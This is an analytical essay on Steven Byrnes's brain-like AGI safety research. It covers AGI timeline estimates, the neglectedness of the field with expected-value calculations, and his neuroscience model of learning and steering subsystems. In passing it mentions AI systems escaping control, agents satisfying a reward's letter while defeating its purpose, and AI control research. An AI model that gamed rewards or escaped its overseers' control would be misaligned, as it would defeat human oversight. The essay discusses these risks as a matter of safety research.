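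Even a very large gap could close within a few years. Suppose growing the company takes one person the equivalent of five years of full-time work, or about 10,000 hours. That is 625 times METR's 16 hours, or a little over nine doublings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put the recent doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, nine doublings would take about three years.

This calculation assumes that a company is one very long METR task, which is doubtful. METR's tasks come with a clear goal and a way to score the result. A founder has to choose the goal and may wait a year to learn whether it was a good one. Dwarkesh Patel writes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. If he is right, extrapolating from test scores will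 keep giving dates that are too early.

Critics have also called the company an absurd standard, since almost no human could meet it. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* makes the same complaint about AGI definitions in general, and one of its readers suggests asking instead whether an AI can do every computer task as well as a median person with suitable training. Byrnes replies that the company is an example, not his definition. He chose something AI obviously can't do yet to jolt people who think there is little room for improvement beyond current systems.

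His actual definition, which he still used in July 2026, has no threshold, so it is harder to say how far LLMs are from meeting it. They can clearly figure some things out, but they are weaker at completing long projects without help. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. If that is typical, LLMs don't yet meet the definition for a single day of technical work at the company that built them, let alone for a project of several years.

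### Whether anything could refute the claim

An obvious objection is that Byrnes's new wording fits almost any result, because under it LLMs can get better at some things but will always be bad at others.

The time horizon at first doubled about every seven months, and more recently about every four. One critic of LLM sceptics argues that, over this period, people repeatedly said the architecture of LLMs would prevent them from doing things that they later did, so a new argument of this kind has to explain how it differs from those that failed. The critic adds that even a sound proof tends to show only that an LLM can't do something by one particular method.

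The sceptic being criticised (not Byrnes) replied that the tests measure only shallow thinking, and that personal judgement was the only way to measure deep thinking. This more or less concedes the complaint, because without a way to measure what LLMs supposedly lack, nobody can find out that they have acquired it.

Byrnes's comparison with chess engines is a better reply. Stockfish will never run a company, however much it improves at chess, and LLMs could likewise have a permanent weakness even while their scores rise. But the comparison isn't evidence that they do. We know Stockfish can't run a company because it only takes in chess positions and puts out moves. For LLMs, the corresponding reason is Byrnes's theory of imitation and continual learning, and he doesn't plan to publish his full case for it.

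Patel defends sometimes revising the criteria for AGI. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It can't, and he concludes that there is more to intelligence and to work than he had realised. This seems reasonable, but anyone who has been wrong about which abilities add up to AGI should also be less sure which missing ability will keep LLMs from getting there.

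Rising scores can count against Byrnes even though he never predicted low ones. Suppose that in 2023 an LLM enthusiast would have put the chance of progress this fast at 60%, and a sceptic at 20%. Someone who thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour the enthusiast by three to one. These numbers are made up, but Byrnes's admission that he would have been surprised by such progress suggests that a sceptic's real estimate would also have been lower than an enthusiast's.

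Byrnes also guesses that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and put none of it online, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would be worse at using it than he would. That test would be unfair, because he would have had a year of practice. A better version would give the same manual to Claude Code and a human programmer, then compare them after a week and again after six months. Byrnes should expect the programmer to pull ahead as the programs build on more of the language's own concepts. If Claude Code kept pace with its weights frozen, that would be strong evidence against his view.

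Several other results would hurt his position:

- An AI manager runs an ordinary business for a few years, at a profit, with nobody rescuing it.
- LLM agents come up with a new approach to AI that experts adopt and consider as original as the best human work.
- LLMs take over most salaried jobs within a few years. Byrnes would bet against 80%, though he says he hasn't thought about it enough to be confident.

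His forecast would gain support if LLMs stayed weak wherever companies hadn't bought specialised training data, even as the models grew. It would gain more if AI managers were still failing to run cafés in 2029, after several more generations of models had passed every written test. A few years of such failures would make the three-year extrapolation look unreasonable, though they wouldn't prove that the weakness is permanent.

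The forecast would be hardest to score if an LLM reached AGI after engineers found a way for it to keep updating its own weights with good new knowledge. Enthusiasts would say that LLMs had reached AGI. Byrnes doesn't expect this to work, but he has said that if somebody managed it, the result would be less friendly and more ruthless than people expect of an LLM. He could then say that he had been wrong about LLMs but right about the danger, or that the new system was no longer an LLM. Scoring the forecast would be easier if he said in advance which he would choose.

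## How neglected the work is and what that makes it worth

Byrnes has another argument for his research that doesn't depend on his doubts about LLMs. Nobody has built AGI in his sense, so nobody knows for sure what kind of algorithm it will use. He argues that different safety researchers should therefore plan for different kinds of algorithm, and far fewer of them are planning for brain-like AGI than for LLMs. He calls this the diplomatic answer to why he works on brain-like AGI, because his other reason is that he expects LLMs to fall short.

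The diplomatic answer could persuade even someone who is 90% sure that LLMs will become AGI. How much it should persuade them depends on how few people work on brain-like AGI safety and whether one more would make a difference.

### Who does the work

The most detailed head counts come from a yearly review of technical AI safety. Its compilers go through published research and estimate how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each line of work has. The first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), estimated about 1,000 FTEs for prosaic alignment, which means training LLMs further so that they give better outputs. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated more than 1,000 for the same kind of work and one (Byrnes) for brain-like AGI safety. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) raised the estimate for brain-like AGI safety to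 between one and five. Both later editions list the Astera Institute as the only funder of brain-like AGI safety.

The numbers are rough. The compilers spent an hour or two on each entry. In 2025 they put the further training of LLMs at more than 500 FTEs "in some sense". That was about half the earlier figure, and it's very unlikely that AI companies had halved these teams. The 2024 review left out Byrnes until he mentioned it in the comments. Counts of the whole field have similar gaps. A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) thinks it leaves out dozens of organisations. But brain-like AGI safety would still be a tiny field even if the reviewers were wrong by a factor of three.

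The 2025 entry names only Byrnes as a researcher, but it lists work by several other people. Seth Herd, whom Byrnes calls a coworker, wrote about how an AI could review its own thoughts before acting on them. Andreas Stuhlmüller contributed *Against RL: The Case for System 2 Learning*, and Eli Sennesh and Maxwell Ramstead proposed an affective-taxis hypothesis for alignment. The grouping is loose, since Herd also writes about LLMs with memory and Stuhlmüller's title is an argument against the kind of AI that Byrnes is preparing for. Byrnes may still be almost the only person working full-time on exactly his problem.

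Others help in smaller ways. Herd found a mistake in a draft about social drives, which led Byrnes to rethink and rewrite the whole draft. After the original series came out, Gunnar Zarncke and a collaborator started compiling a list of possible human instincts, and Zarncke's small team began simulating a simple world where an agent learns with the help of such instincts. These people have no regular meeting place, and Byrnes isn't sure they should have one, because their work overlaps so much with other AI safety research.

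That overlap also makes the researchers hard to count. The 2025 reviewers estimated that 20 to 70 FTEs work on the safety of RL agents in general, including the problem of agents that satisfy the letter of a reward function but defeat its purpose. A brain-like AGI would have that problem too. They estimated that another four work on human inductive biases, studying how people learn things like trust and honesty in the hope that AI systems could learn them the same way. If all these researchers count as Byrnes's colleagues, there are dozens of them, still far fewer than work on LLMs.

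Funding is similarly uneven. Byrnes cites an estimate of about $150 million a year for AGI safety worldwide, including the safety teams at AI companies. He thinks all technical alignment research unrelated to LLMs, of which his own is only a part, gets well under 1% of this, or less than $1.5 million. That may be too low, because the 2024 review records over $10 million of announced funding in 2023 and 2024 for AI systems that would have to prove their actions safe, and much of that research isn't specific to LLMs. Byrnes points out that the total also depends on what counts as safety spending. Some people would include everything Anthropic spends, which he puts at over $5 billion a year, while others think the AI companies haven't even recognised the hard parts of the problem.

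He thinks newcomers with good ideas have a decent chance of finding funding, and that funders have a decent chance of finding them. But he warns them against ordinary science grants. Early on, he looked for projects that would satisfy a conventional funder and also help with AGI safety. He concluded that blogging as a hobby was far more useful than working all day on the best project he could find that did both. If he is right, a university laboratory with a loosely related grant adds much less to this field than one would expect from the size of its staff.

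### What one more researcher is worth

An additional researcher tends to add more in a small field because returns diminish. The first few researchers can take the most promising questions, so later ones have to look harder for useful work. People often model this by assuming that progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, *n*. Each doubling then adds the same amount, so going from 10 people to 20 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One more person adds about 1/*n*, but their work only matters if the scenario they are preparing for happens. If that has probability *p*, the expected value of one more researcher is roughly *p*/*n*.

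To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that the first AGI is brain-like, with 10 people preparing for that, and a 90% chance that it is an LLM, with 1,000 people preparing for that.

- One more person on brain-like AGI is worth 0.1/10 = 0.01.
- One more person on LLMs is worth 0.9/1,000 = 0.0009.

One more researcher on brain-like AGI is worth about 11 times as much as one more on language models, although the brain-like scenario is nine times less likely. Under the same assumptions, the best way to divide the researchers is in proportion to the probabilities, so 101 of the 1,010 people in the example should work on brain-like AGI, ten times as many as do now. The advantage disappears only if the probability of the brain-like scenario is below about 1%, which is the share of researchers already working on it.

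This calculation leaves out three ways the work could come to nothing: the problem may be too hard, developers may ignore the solution, or someone else, perhaps an AI, may solve it first. Each requires a discount factor, and the factors multiply. The two kinds of research break even when the product is 0.0009/0.01, or 0.09. If each factor is 0.5, the product is 0.125, and a researcher working on brain-like AGI still does about 1.4 times as much good as one working on LLMs. If each is 0.4, the product is 0.064, and the researcher would do more good working on LLMs.

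So the 11-to-1 advantage is fragile. After three discounts of one half each, the best division of the 1,010 people has about 14 working on brain-like AGI, only four more than now. That supports adding a few researchers, but hardly justifies moving a large part of the field.

The discounts also have to be relative to LLM safety, where plenty of work will also fail or go unread. If half the value of LLM safety work is lost this way, the break-even point for brain-like AGI falls to 0.045. The 10% was the chance that the first AGI is brain-like, so it already allows for LLMs reaching AGI first, and a further discount for that possibility would count it twice.

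The head counts matter as much as the discounts. This table keeps the probabilities at 10% and 90%.

| People on brain-like AGI | People on LLM safety | Advantage before discounts | Break-even discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 37 to 1 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 11 to 1 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 300 | 3.3 to 1 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 2.2 to 1 | 0.45 |

Three is the middle of the 2025 estimate. The figure of 300 excludes most of the staff who fine-tune LLMs at AI companies, on the grounds that much of their job is to improve a product. (The 2024 reviewers themselves called this work a "non-agenda".) The figure of 50 also includes people working on RL safety in general. All of these figures are defensible, and they give an advantage of between about two and nearly forty.

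The formula is also open to doubt. It probably works badly for very small fields, where a second person can contribute more than the first because they can check each other's work, as Herd did for Byrnes. It also assumes that research on one kind of AI contributes nothing to the safety of the other. But Byrnes points out that researchers in AI control, who look for ways to get useful work out of systems they don't trust, want secure test environments too, and what he learns may carry over to LLMs. Finally, the formula can't account for harm, and publishing ideas about how the brain learns could speed up AGI.

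### The empty slot

Two of the three discounts depend on how the research is supposed to reach the developers who need it. These developers would find that the obvious reward functions have stopped working and search the literature for a better one. Byrnes pictures a slot in their source code labelled "reward function", and he wants the literature to help them fill it with pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, and an account of which parts they can test in advance.

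Byrnes has some reason to doubt that anyone clever enough to invent the algorithm could also work out the reward function. He says RL researchers have always been much more interested in how to maximise a reward function than in what it should be. Their few ideas about what it should be include rewarding curiosity, adding small rewards for intermediate steps, and inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. He thinks neuroscience is equally lopsided, with many thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward and practically none on how it decides what is rewarding. A laboratory can study the first question without the second, since it only needs to know that rats like cheese and dislike electric shocks.

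He also doubts that companies will feel any immediate commercial pressure to do the most important alignment research. As long as a brain-like system is too weak to escape control, a crude reward function should be enough to make it impressive and profitable, so the pressure would come late.

This supports the claim that the work is neglected and likely to stay so, but it gives less reason to expect that developers will use the results. They would have to notice the problem, look for a solution, trust what they find, and use it even if it makes their product worse. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to become superhuman very quickly once the algorithm works. If so, its developers won't have time to do years of research themselves, which makes research done beforehand more valuable, but they will also have less time to notice that they need it.

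Tractability looks worse. Byrnes spent most of 2024 on neuroscience and felt he was moving quickly. In 2025 he turned to the alignment problem, which he compared to wading through waist-deep mud. Neuroscientists have done many experiments that bear on his questions about the brain, but nobody can experiment on AGI because it doesn't exist. By the end of the year, he thought both of his general plans had severe problems that might be unsolvable, and he had no better ideas, though he had a long list of things he had come to understand that year.

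His goal for 2026 was to make progress towards either a solution or a proof that there isn't one. A proof would give developers nothing to put in their system, so it would help only if it persuaded them, or a government, not to build the system.

Byrnes lists eight research programmes and rates his enthusiasm for each out of five stars. Four get five stars: working out how human social instincts operate, teaching an AGI to extend concepts such as "helpful" to unfamiliar cases, proving anything at all about what its learned concepts mean, and fitting all the pieces together into a complete plan. The general study of reward functions gets four. Secure test environments, a large and readable store of human knowledge, and an independent check of his neuroscience get three each.

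He says that if the neuroscience is wrong, readers should throw out the rest of the series as well. For a funder deciding whether to pay for ten more people, this makes checking the neuroscience more attractive than its three-star rating suggests. The check would cost far less than the research that depends on it, and if the neuroscience turned out to be wrong, the funder could avoid spending money on that research.

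### Leaving it to the AIs

Byrnes grants that his preparations will have been mostly irrelevant if LLMs become AGI soon, but the 90% in the example already accounts for that possibility.

Another objection holds even if brain-like AGI comes first. LLMs may stop short of AGI and still become very good research assistants, and in a few years they may do Byrnes's work faster and better than he can. Similar hopes are common in the field. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a group of research programmes under the heading "Make AI solve it".

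Suppose, for illustration, that by 2031 an AI can do in a week what a human researcher does in a year. Ten years of a researcher's work before then would save the AI ten weeks. That work is nearly worthless if developers are willing to wait ten weeks before switching on a more powerful system, but it is worth a great deal if they aren't, or if people have to tell the AI whether it is on the right track.

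Byrnes's experience suggests how far off this was at the end of 2025. He asked LLMs to check nearly all his complete drafts for mistakes, typos and unexplained jargon. He said their advice was usually bad but sometimes useful, and he didn't use them to think through new research. That was most of a year ago, and models have improved a lot since. But he expects LLMs to remain worse than people at inventing new paradigms, and solving his problem might require something close to a new one.

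If he is wrong about this, AI research assistants will help the people trying to build brain-like AGI as well as those trying to make it safe, and will probably help the builders more. A builder who tries a new learning algorithm can see within hours or days whether the agent scores higher, and an AI can run thousands of such trials. There is no comparable test of a reward function for a superhuman agent, because a failure might kill everyone. People who already understand the problem well would have to check an AI's proposed answer, and there are currently between one and five of them.

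This objection justifies valuing the work less, perhaps much less for the routine parts, such as searching the neuroscience literature or writing simulation code. It is weaker for work on what a good answer would look like.

### How soon another paradigm could arrive

How much safety work can be done before AGI arrives depends on how soon it arrives. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AGI may not be far away, in reply to people who say it must be because it needs a new paradigm. He accepts for the sake of argument that it needs one, then estimates how long a new paradigm would take.

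Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. LLMs and the transformer date from 2017, nine years ago, so the next advance of that size should be about nine years away. Modern deep learning dates from 2010, so the next advance as big as that should be about sixteen years away. These are median estimates. Alexander also gives a 25% chance of a new paradigm as big as LLMs within three years, and of one as big as deep learning within five.

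He doesn't show how he gets from nine years to three, but a simple formula reproduces his numbers. It sets the chance of waiting more than another *s* years at *a*/(*a* + *s*), where *a* is the number of years since the last big advance. With *a* = 9, the chance of waiting more than another nine years is 9/18, or 50%. The chance of waiting more than another three is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of an advance within three years. With *a* = 16, the chance of an advance reaches 25% after a little over five years.

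Alexander answers two objections. The first is that later discoveries may be harder to make than earlier ones. He replies that the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI may soon add to it, so he thinks Lindy's Law, if anything, overestimates the wait. The second is that it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. He replies that most of that time was spent scaling up, and the computing power already exists.

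The method's weakness is that each estimate uses little evidence, only the time since the last advance and a judgement about which advances count as equally big. In Alexander's own list of landmarks, the one after the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 is modern deep learning in 2010. Someone who applied his method in 1976 would have expected the next landmark around 1985, but it came 25 years later than that. The formula gave a wait that long about a one in five chance, so the miss doesn't refute it, but it does show how wide the range of possible waits is.

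A new paradigm also might not be brain-like or lead to AGI. If half of all advances as big as LLMs would be enough for AGI, and half of those would be brain-like in Byrnes's sense, Alexander's 25% chance of such an advance within three years becomes about a 6% chance of brain-like AGI. Over ten years, the formula gives a 53% chance of the advance, and so about 13% for brain-like AGI. Both halves are guesses, but with them the 10% in the worked example seems a reasonable starting figure.

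Alexander also argues that a new paradigm might hardly interrupt progress. AI companies have little reason to gamble on other approaches while bigger LLMs keep getting better. If bigger LLMs stopped getting better, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try proposals they already have, and then progress would resume where it left off. This assumes that one of those proposals works. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how the brain's learning algorithm works. If he is right, the companies could spend years looking for it.

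If Alexander is right, though, the developers with the empty slot would be a large AI company with enormous computing power and at most a few months to fill the slot. They could use only what other people had already written. At the 2025 head count, three years of preparation comes to 3 to 15 researcher-years, and a newcomer would spend part of that time learning the subject. Byrnes says learning it takes much less time than in an older field such as particle physics.

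## How the brain is thought to learn and to want things

Anyone who takes up this work has to start with Byrnes's model of the brain, because the rest of his series depends on it. In the model, a large part of the brain learns everything it knows within a lifetime, and a small part, which follows a genetic plan, determines what feels good or bad. Desires come from the interaction between them. Byrnes presents this as his own view rather than a consensus, which he says neuroscience never has.

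### Learning from scratch

Byrnes thinks most of the brain is useless to an animal at first and becomes useful only by learning. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026) defines a system as learning from scratch if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and improve only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A neural network that starts with random weights fits this definition, and so does an empty memory stick, which is useful only after something is stored on it.

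Unlike the old idea of the mind as a blank slate, Byrnes's definition allows the genes to supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and the speed at which each region learns at each age. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, could contain 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places and still meet the definition. But the genes couldn't supply ready-made knowledge, such as what a face looks like.

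Learning from scratch can also produce behaviour we would rightly call innate. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song from birth, but which has to learn how to sing one. The bird sings at random, keeps what its brainstem recognises as good, and eventually sings like the rest of its species.

Brains also change in ways that have little to do with this kind of learning. For instance, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive after it has won several fights. Byrnes compares this to a program that keeps a tally. Such a program stores perhaps a single number, whereas a learning algorithm adjusts thousands or millions of numbers and usually works better if an engineer makes it bigger.

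### The two subsystems

Byrnes calls the parts of the brain that learn from scratch the Learning Subsystem, and the rest the Steering Subsystem.

| Part of the brain | Share of volume | Subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex and striatum, including the hippocampus and most of the amygdala | about 80% | Learning |
| Cerebellum | about 10% | Learning |
| Hypothalamus, brainstem and a few small structures | under 10% | Steering |

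He used to put the Learning Subsystem's share at 96%. In July 2024 he lowered it to "more than 90%" after deciding that two deep structures, the thalamus and the pallidum, didn't clearly belong in it. The exact boundary is partly a matter of judgement, but the Learning Subsystem is by far the larger part by either estimate.

The Steering Subsystem consists of many specific rules. *Two subsystems*, the next post in his series, compares them to the part of a company's tax software that attaches a particular form to every Californian return. An animal's rules might include getting goosebumps when cold, or feeling hungry and growing more slowly when underfed. Some rules produce behaviour without learning. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird of prey, connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run. *The short-term predictor*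 points out that a hardwired flinch works from birth, whereas learning to flinch usually takes a few blows to the face.

The mouse's escape circuit needs visual information, and Byrnes argues that it can't get this from the visual cortex. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, the cells that may learn to represent approaching birds will differ from one mouse to the next, so the genes can't specify a connection to them in advance. This would explain why mammals have a second visual system, the superior colliculus in the brainstem, and why taste and smell also go to both subsystems. Byrnes would build this duplication into an AGI, though the neuroscientist David Linden has cited it as an example of clumsy evolutionary design.

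The division resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory from the 1960s and 70s in which evolution stacked a limbic system and then a neocortex on top of a reptilian brain. Byrnes agrees that this theory is wrong, because the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers half a billion years ago. He thinks those animals had simple versions of both his subsystems, which have since grown more elaborate.

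This division alone doesn't explain how people can have strong feelings about debt, popularity or the cake in the fridge, since the hypothalamus has no cells that represent them. Byrnes proposes that a set of learned predictors translates thoughts into a form that hardwired circuits can use.

### One thought, step by step

Suppose you are at your desk, a little hungry, and you remember that there is cake in the fridge. Byrnes thinks roughly this happens:

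1. The cortex produces a thought, such as "I'll walk to the fridge and eat the cake". Your senses and your model of the world limit what it can produce. (You can't believe you are looking at a cake on your desk if there isn't one.) Within those limits, your brain has learned which thoughts to produce, much as it has learned which actions to take.
2. The learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, receive signals from the cortex. Each one guesses a particular signal from the Steering Subsystem. One might predict salivation, another the taste of sugar, and another the release of a stress hormone. One predicts valence, which is how good or bad the thought is overall. There may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors.
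3. The Steering Subsystem combines the guesses with its own information about hunger, pain and taste. If that information gives no reason to disagree, the guessed valence becomes the actual valence. Otherwise, hardwired circuits override the guess. The actual valence serves as the reward.
4. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and can control your muscles, so you get up. If it is negative, the thought disappears and the cortex produces another.
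5. The predictors adjust so that their next guesses will be closer to the signals that actually came, and the cortex becomes more likely to produce thoughts that turned out well.

Byrnes calls the set of guesses in the second step a scorecard. Each entry means the same thing in everyone, so a hardwired circuit can respond to "about to taste sugar" without any concept of a fridge. The thoughts that set off each entry differ from person to person. If you imagine a very salty cracker, you will probably start to salivate, although you can't salivate on command the way you can wiggle a thumb.

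The other entries can also change a thought's final valence. Suppose you are nauseous and pick up the phone to order a cake for next week. The valence predictor may assign the thought a positive valence, because cake has been good in the past. But another predictor predicts that the thought will lead to eating, and the Steering Subsystem assigns negative valence to the combination of eating and nausea. So ordering the cake feels slightly disgusting, even though you know you will be well by the time it arrives.

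Rats show something similar in what Byrnes calls the Dead Sea salt experiment. The rats learned that a lever appeared just before a squirt of unpleasantly salty water, and they avoided the lever. When researchers then made them short of salt for the first time in their lives, the rats went straight to the lever, before they had tasted salt in that state. If they had learned only a single value for the lever, it would still have been negative, and they would have kept avoiding it. In Byrnes's model, a separate predictor predicts the salt, and hardwired circuits that respond to the shortage override the lever's negative valence. This is fairly good evidence that the brain predicts more than reward alone, though a rat that remembered the salt and knew it needed some would behave the same way.

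An override can also come after a long time when nothing happens. The psychiatrist David Burns has described standing at the top of a 12-foot ladder as a schoolboy who was afraid of heights. After about 15 minutes his terror suddenly vanished, and he was no longer afraid of ladders afterwards. Byrnes suggests that a brainstem circuit eventually cut off the fear because nothing was happening, and that the resulting error signal retrained the predictors. He admits that this explanation feels like speculation piled on speculation.

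Decisions often involve several thoughts in a row. You think of going to the gym, then of going to a café, and the better option persists. Byrnes thinks these thoughts can't occur at the same time because each is a pattern of activity across much of the cortex, and both would use many of the same cells. Recordings from the hippocampus suggest that rats also consider options one at a time. At a fork in a maze, a rat's brain activity represents one path and then the other.

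### How reward spreads to a plan

Nothing pleasant happens while you walk to the fridge, so the walk must get its appeal from the cake. Reinforcement learning has a standard way to make this happen, called temporal-difference (TD) learning. It works like the tic-tac-toe player's surprise, with one added term:

error = reward + discount × next value − current value

The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. As before, the value then moves by a fraction of the error:

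new value = current value + learning rate × error

One example has two steps, "walk to the fridge" and "eat cake". The cake brings a reward of 1 and the walk brings none. The discount factor is 1, the learning rate is 0.5, both values start at 0, and nothing follows the cake. On the first trial, the walk leads to a step whose value is still 0, so the error is 0 and the walk's value stays at 0. Eating the cake then gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of eating rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the walk leads to a step whose value is now 0.5, so the walk's error is 0.5 and its value rises to 0.25.

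| Trial | Error, walk | Value of walk afterwards | Error, eat | Value of eating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

After ten trials the values are about 0.99 and 0.999, so the walk is almost as attractive as the cake. The error at the cake is close to zero because you now expect the cake. If you find on the fourth trial that someone else has eaten it, the error at that step is −0.875, and next time the walk will become less attractive too.

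Real brains contain signals very similar to these errors. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that many dopamine neurons in monkeys fire when a reward is unexpected, respond less once the monkey has learned to expect it, and briefly stop firing if it doesn't come. This is one of the best-known findings in neuroscience, but researchers still disagree about what it means. Dopamine sometimes rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward, which is how value would behave. Priestley and Akam (2026) note that this is hard to reconcile with evidence, from many species and settings, that dopamine has key properties of a prediction error. A rival to the reinforcement learning account holds that dopamine helps animals learn what causes what, and a listener asked the neuroscientist Vijay Namboodiri to compare the two accounts in a podcast from The Transmitter (2024).

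Byrnes also departs from the textbook definition of value used by AI researchers, which is the expected total of all future rewards. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (revised July 2024), he proposes that the brain's valence is closer to a prediction of the next verdict from the Steering Subsystem, whenever it comes. In the cake example, the only reward comes at the end, so both versions give the same numbers. They differ for a stubbed toe. If pain counts as −1 per second, the textbook value is −20 for a toe that hurts for 20 seconds and −40 for one that hurts for 40. In Byrnes's version, both are about −1. He says this fits his own experience, because five minutes later he wouldn't remember which toe had hurt for longer. That is thin evidence, and he concedes that with a more complicated reward function, either version could produce the same results as the other. He doesn't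 think the choice matters much.

The speed of learning is a bigger difficulty. Byrnes gives the example of going upstairs to fetch a sweater, which takes 30 seconds. If the brain learned in time steps of a tenth of a second, the trip would have 300 steps. The procedure in the table moves value back by only one step per trial, so someone would have to make the trip about 300 times before the first step had any appeal. Byrnes answers that the thought "I'm going to put on my sweater" stays in mind throughout the walk, so the predictors can attach the pleasure directly to that thought, even after a single trip.

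This also suggests how people might plan. An idle thought about cake sometimes leads to a possible plan, which sometimes leads to a decision and then to eating cake. Each thought is closer to the reward than the one before, so it has a higher value, and the person tends to move from daydreaming to eating. Byrnes says he has no rigorous model of this part. One reader objected that vividly imagining a cake probably activates the idea of eating cake more strongly than looking up the nearest cash machine does, although looking up the machine is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes replied that some signal in the cortex must distinguish workable plans from fantasies, since people can tell them apart, and that the predictors can learn to use it. In January 2026 he rewrote this part of the series so that it no longer depends on what that signal is.

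Byrnes's model explains a trip to the fridge much more precisely than a plan that takes years. His own test for AGI is founding a company, which needs the long-term planning that the model explains least well.

### Other drives, other desires

The learning rule in the cake example could also make an animal want to bury cake instead of eating it. Suppose the animal's Steering Subsystem gives a reward of 1 for burying food and nothing for eating it, and the two steps are now "carry it to the garden" and "bury it". After three trials, the values of these steps are 0.5 and 0.875, as before, while the value of eating cake is still 0.

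Byrnes explains the difference between people and squirrels by what their brainstems reward. Both have a cortex that runs a broadly similar learning algorithm, but a squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn, while a person's might reward high social status. He calls this explanation oversimplified. Similarly, the learning algorithm in a game program such as MuZero can master chess or Go, depending on the reward and data it gets.

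Goals depend on what a person has learned, as well as on innate drives. No hardwired circuit can reward getting out of debt, because the Steering Subsystem has no concept of debt. People want to get out of debt because they have learned that it leads to things their innate drives make unpleasant. Two people with identical drives can therefore want different things. Byrnes would like another slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, because he once ate some and found it delicious. Someone who has never heard of the cake can't want it, even if they love sugar and cream.

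A programmer could choose to reward a rising balance in a company's bank account, but some choices of reward would keep the system from becoming intelligent. Byrnes thinks an AGI would probably need an innate drive for curiosity early in its training, because RL programs without one tend to get stuck in games where rewards are rare. It may also need a drive to pay attention to people, language or technology, or it might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds. He thinks the programmer could turn these drives off once the AGI is capable, because it would then seek information as a means to whatever else it wanted.

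### What the evidence supports

It is well established that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn, that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain inborn circuits for things like hunger and body temperature, and that dopamine is involved in learning from reward. Byrnes goes further. He hypothesizes that the Learning Subsystem does nothing useful until it has learned to, that the boundary between it and the inborn circuits is roughly where he puts it, and that a large set of predictors connects the two sides. Neuroscientists have mostly not tried to test these claims.

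If Byrnes is right, the Steering Subsystem must produce every useful behavior that newborns haven't learned. A 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph supports this, arguing that the cortex doesn't control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. But studies of newborns are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns stick out their tongues to imitate adults or in response to anything interesting, including flashing lights and bursts of music. Babies can also learn in the womb, and by three months they have been awake for about four million seconds. Byrnes can therefore attribute an early skill of the cortex to early learning, which makes his hypothesis harder to refute.

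Byrnes puts more weight on cortical uniformity, the idea that every part of the cortex runs much the same algorithm. Different areas handle vision, language, movement and planning, but their structure is similar, and regions with three layers of cells shade into regions with six. If so, the areas must do different things mostly because they have learned different things, just as transformers produce text, images or music depending on their training. The cortex is not perfectly uniform. One study distinguished 180 areas, and a commenter on Byrnes's post pointed to differences in how regions develop. Byrnes agrees the differences are real but compares them to different settings of one algorithm.

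Unusual brains show how flexible the cortex can be. *The Cerebellum Beyond Motor Control* describes patient EG, a lawyer who learned at 25 that she had no left temporal lobe, a region most people rely on for language. Her right temporal lobe had taken over. She scored in the 98th percentile for vocabulary and later taught herself Russian. Her case shows that the location of language in the brain isn't fixed, but the cortex may still start with some knowledge of language, because both temporal lobes might have similar inborn structure.

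People born without a cerebellum are a similar case. Some of them live independently and hold jobs, although a normal cerebellum contains more than half the brain's neurons. Byrnes concludes that an AGI could probably do without one. That seems reasonable, but these cases don't show whether a normal cerebellum learns from scratch, since the rest of the brain has all of childhood to compensate. They are consistent with his view that the cerebellum has the limited job of predicting a fraction of a second ahead. The neuroscientist Javier Medina similarly says in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Many parts of the brain are involved in prediction* that the cerebellum is especially good at predicting roughly the next 300 milliseconds.

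Byrnes has a more direct argument, based on the wiring of the cerebellum. It has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many different combinations. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, or eight billion bits, which is under 0.16 bits per granule cell even if the genome did nothing else. So it can't specify each cell's connections individually, and Byrnes thinks they are random at a small scale. If so, the cells that receive the mixed signals can only use them by learning what they mean. The calculation doesn't prove that the wiring is random, though, because a short genetic rule could produce an orderly pattern across billions of cells. Byrnes has better evidence from fruit flies, where genetically identical animals have different wiring in the corresponding cells. He isn't sure whether the same is true of vertebrates.

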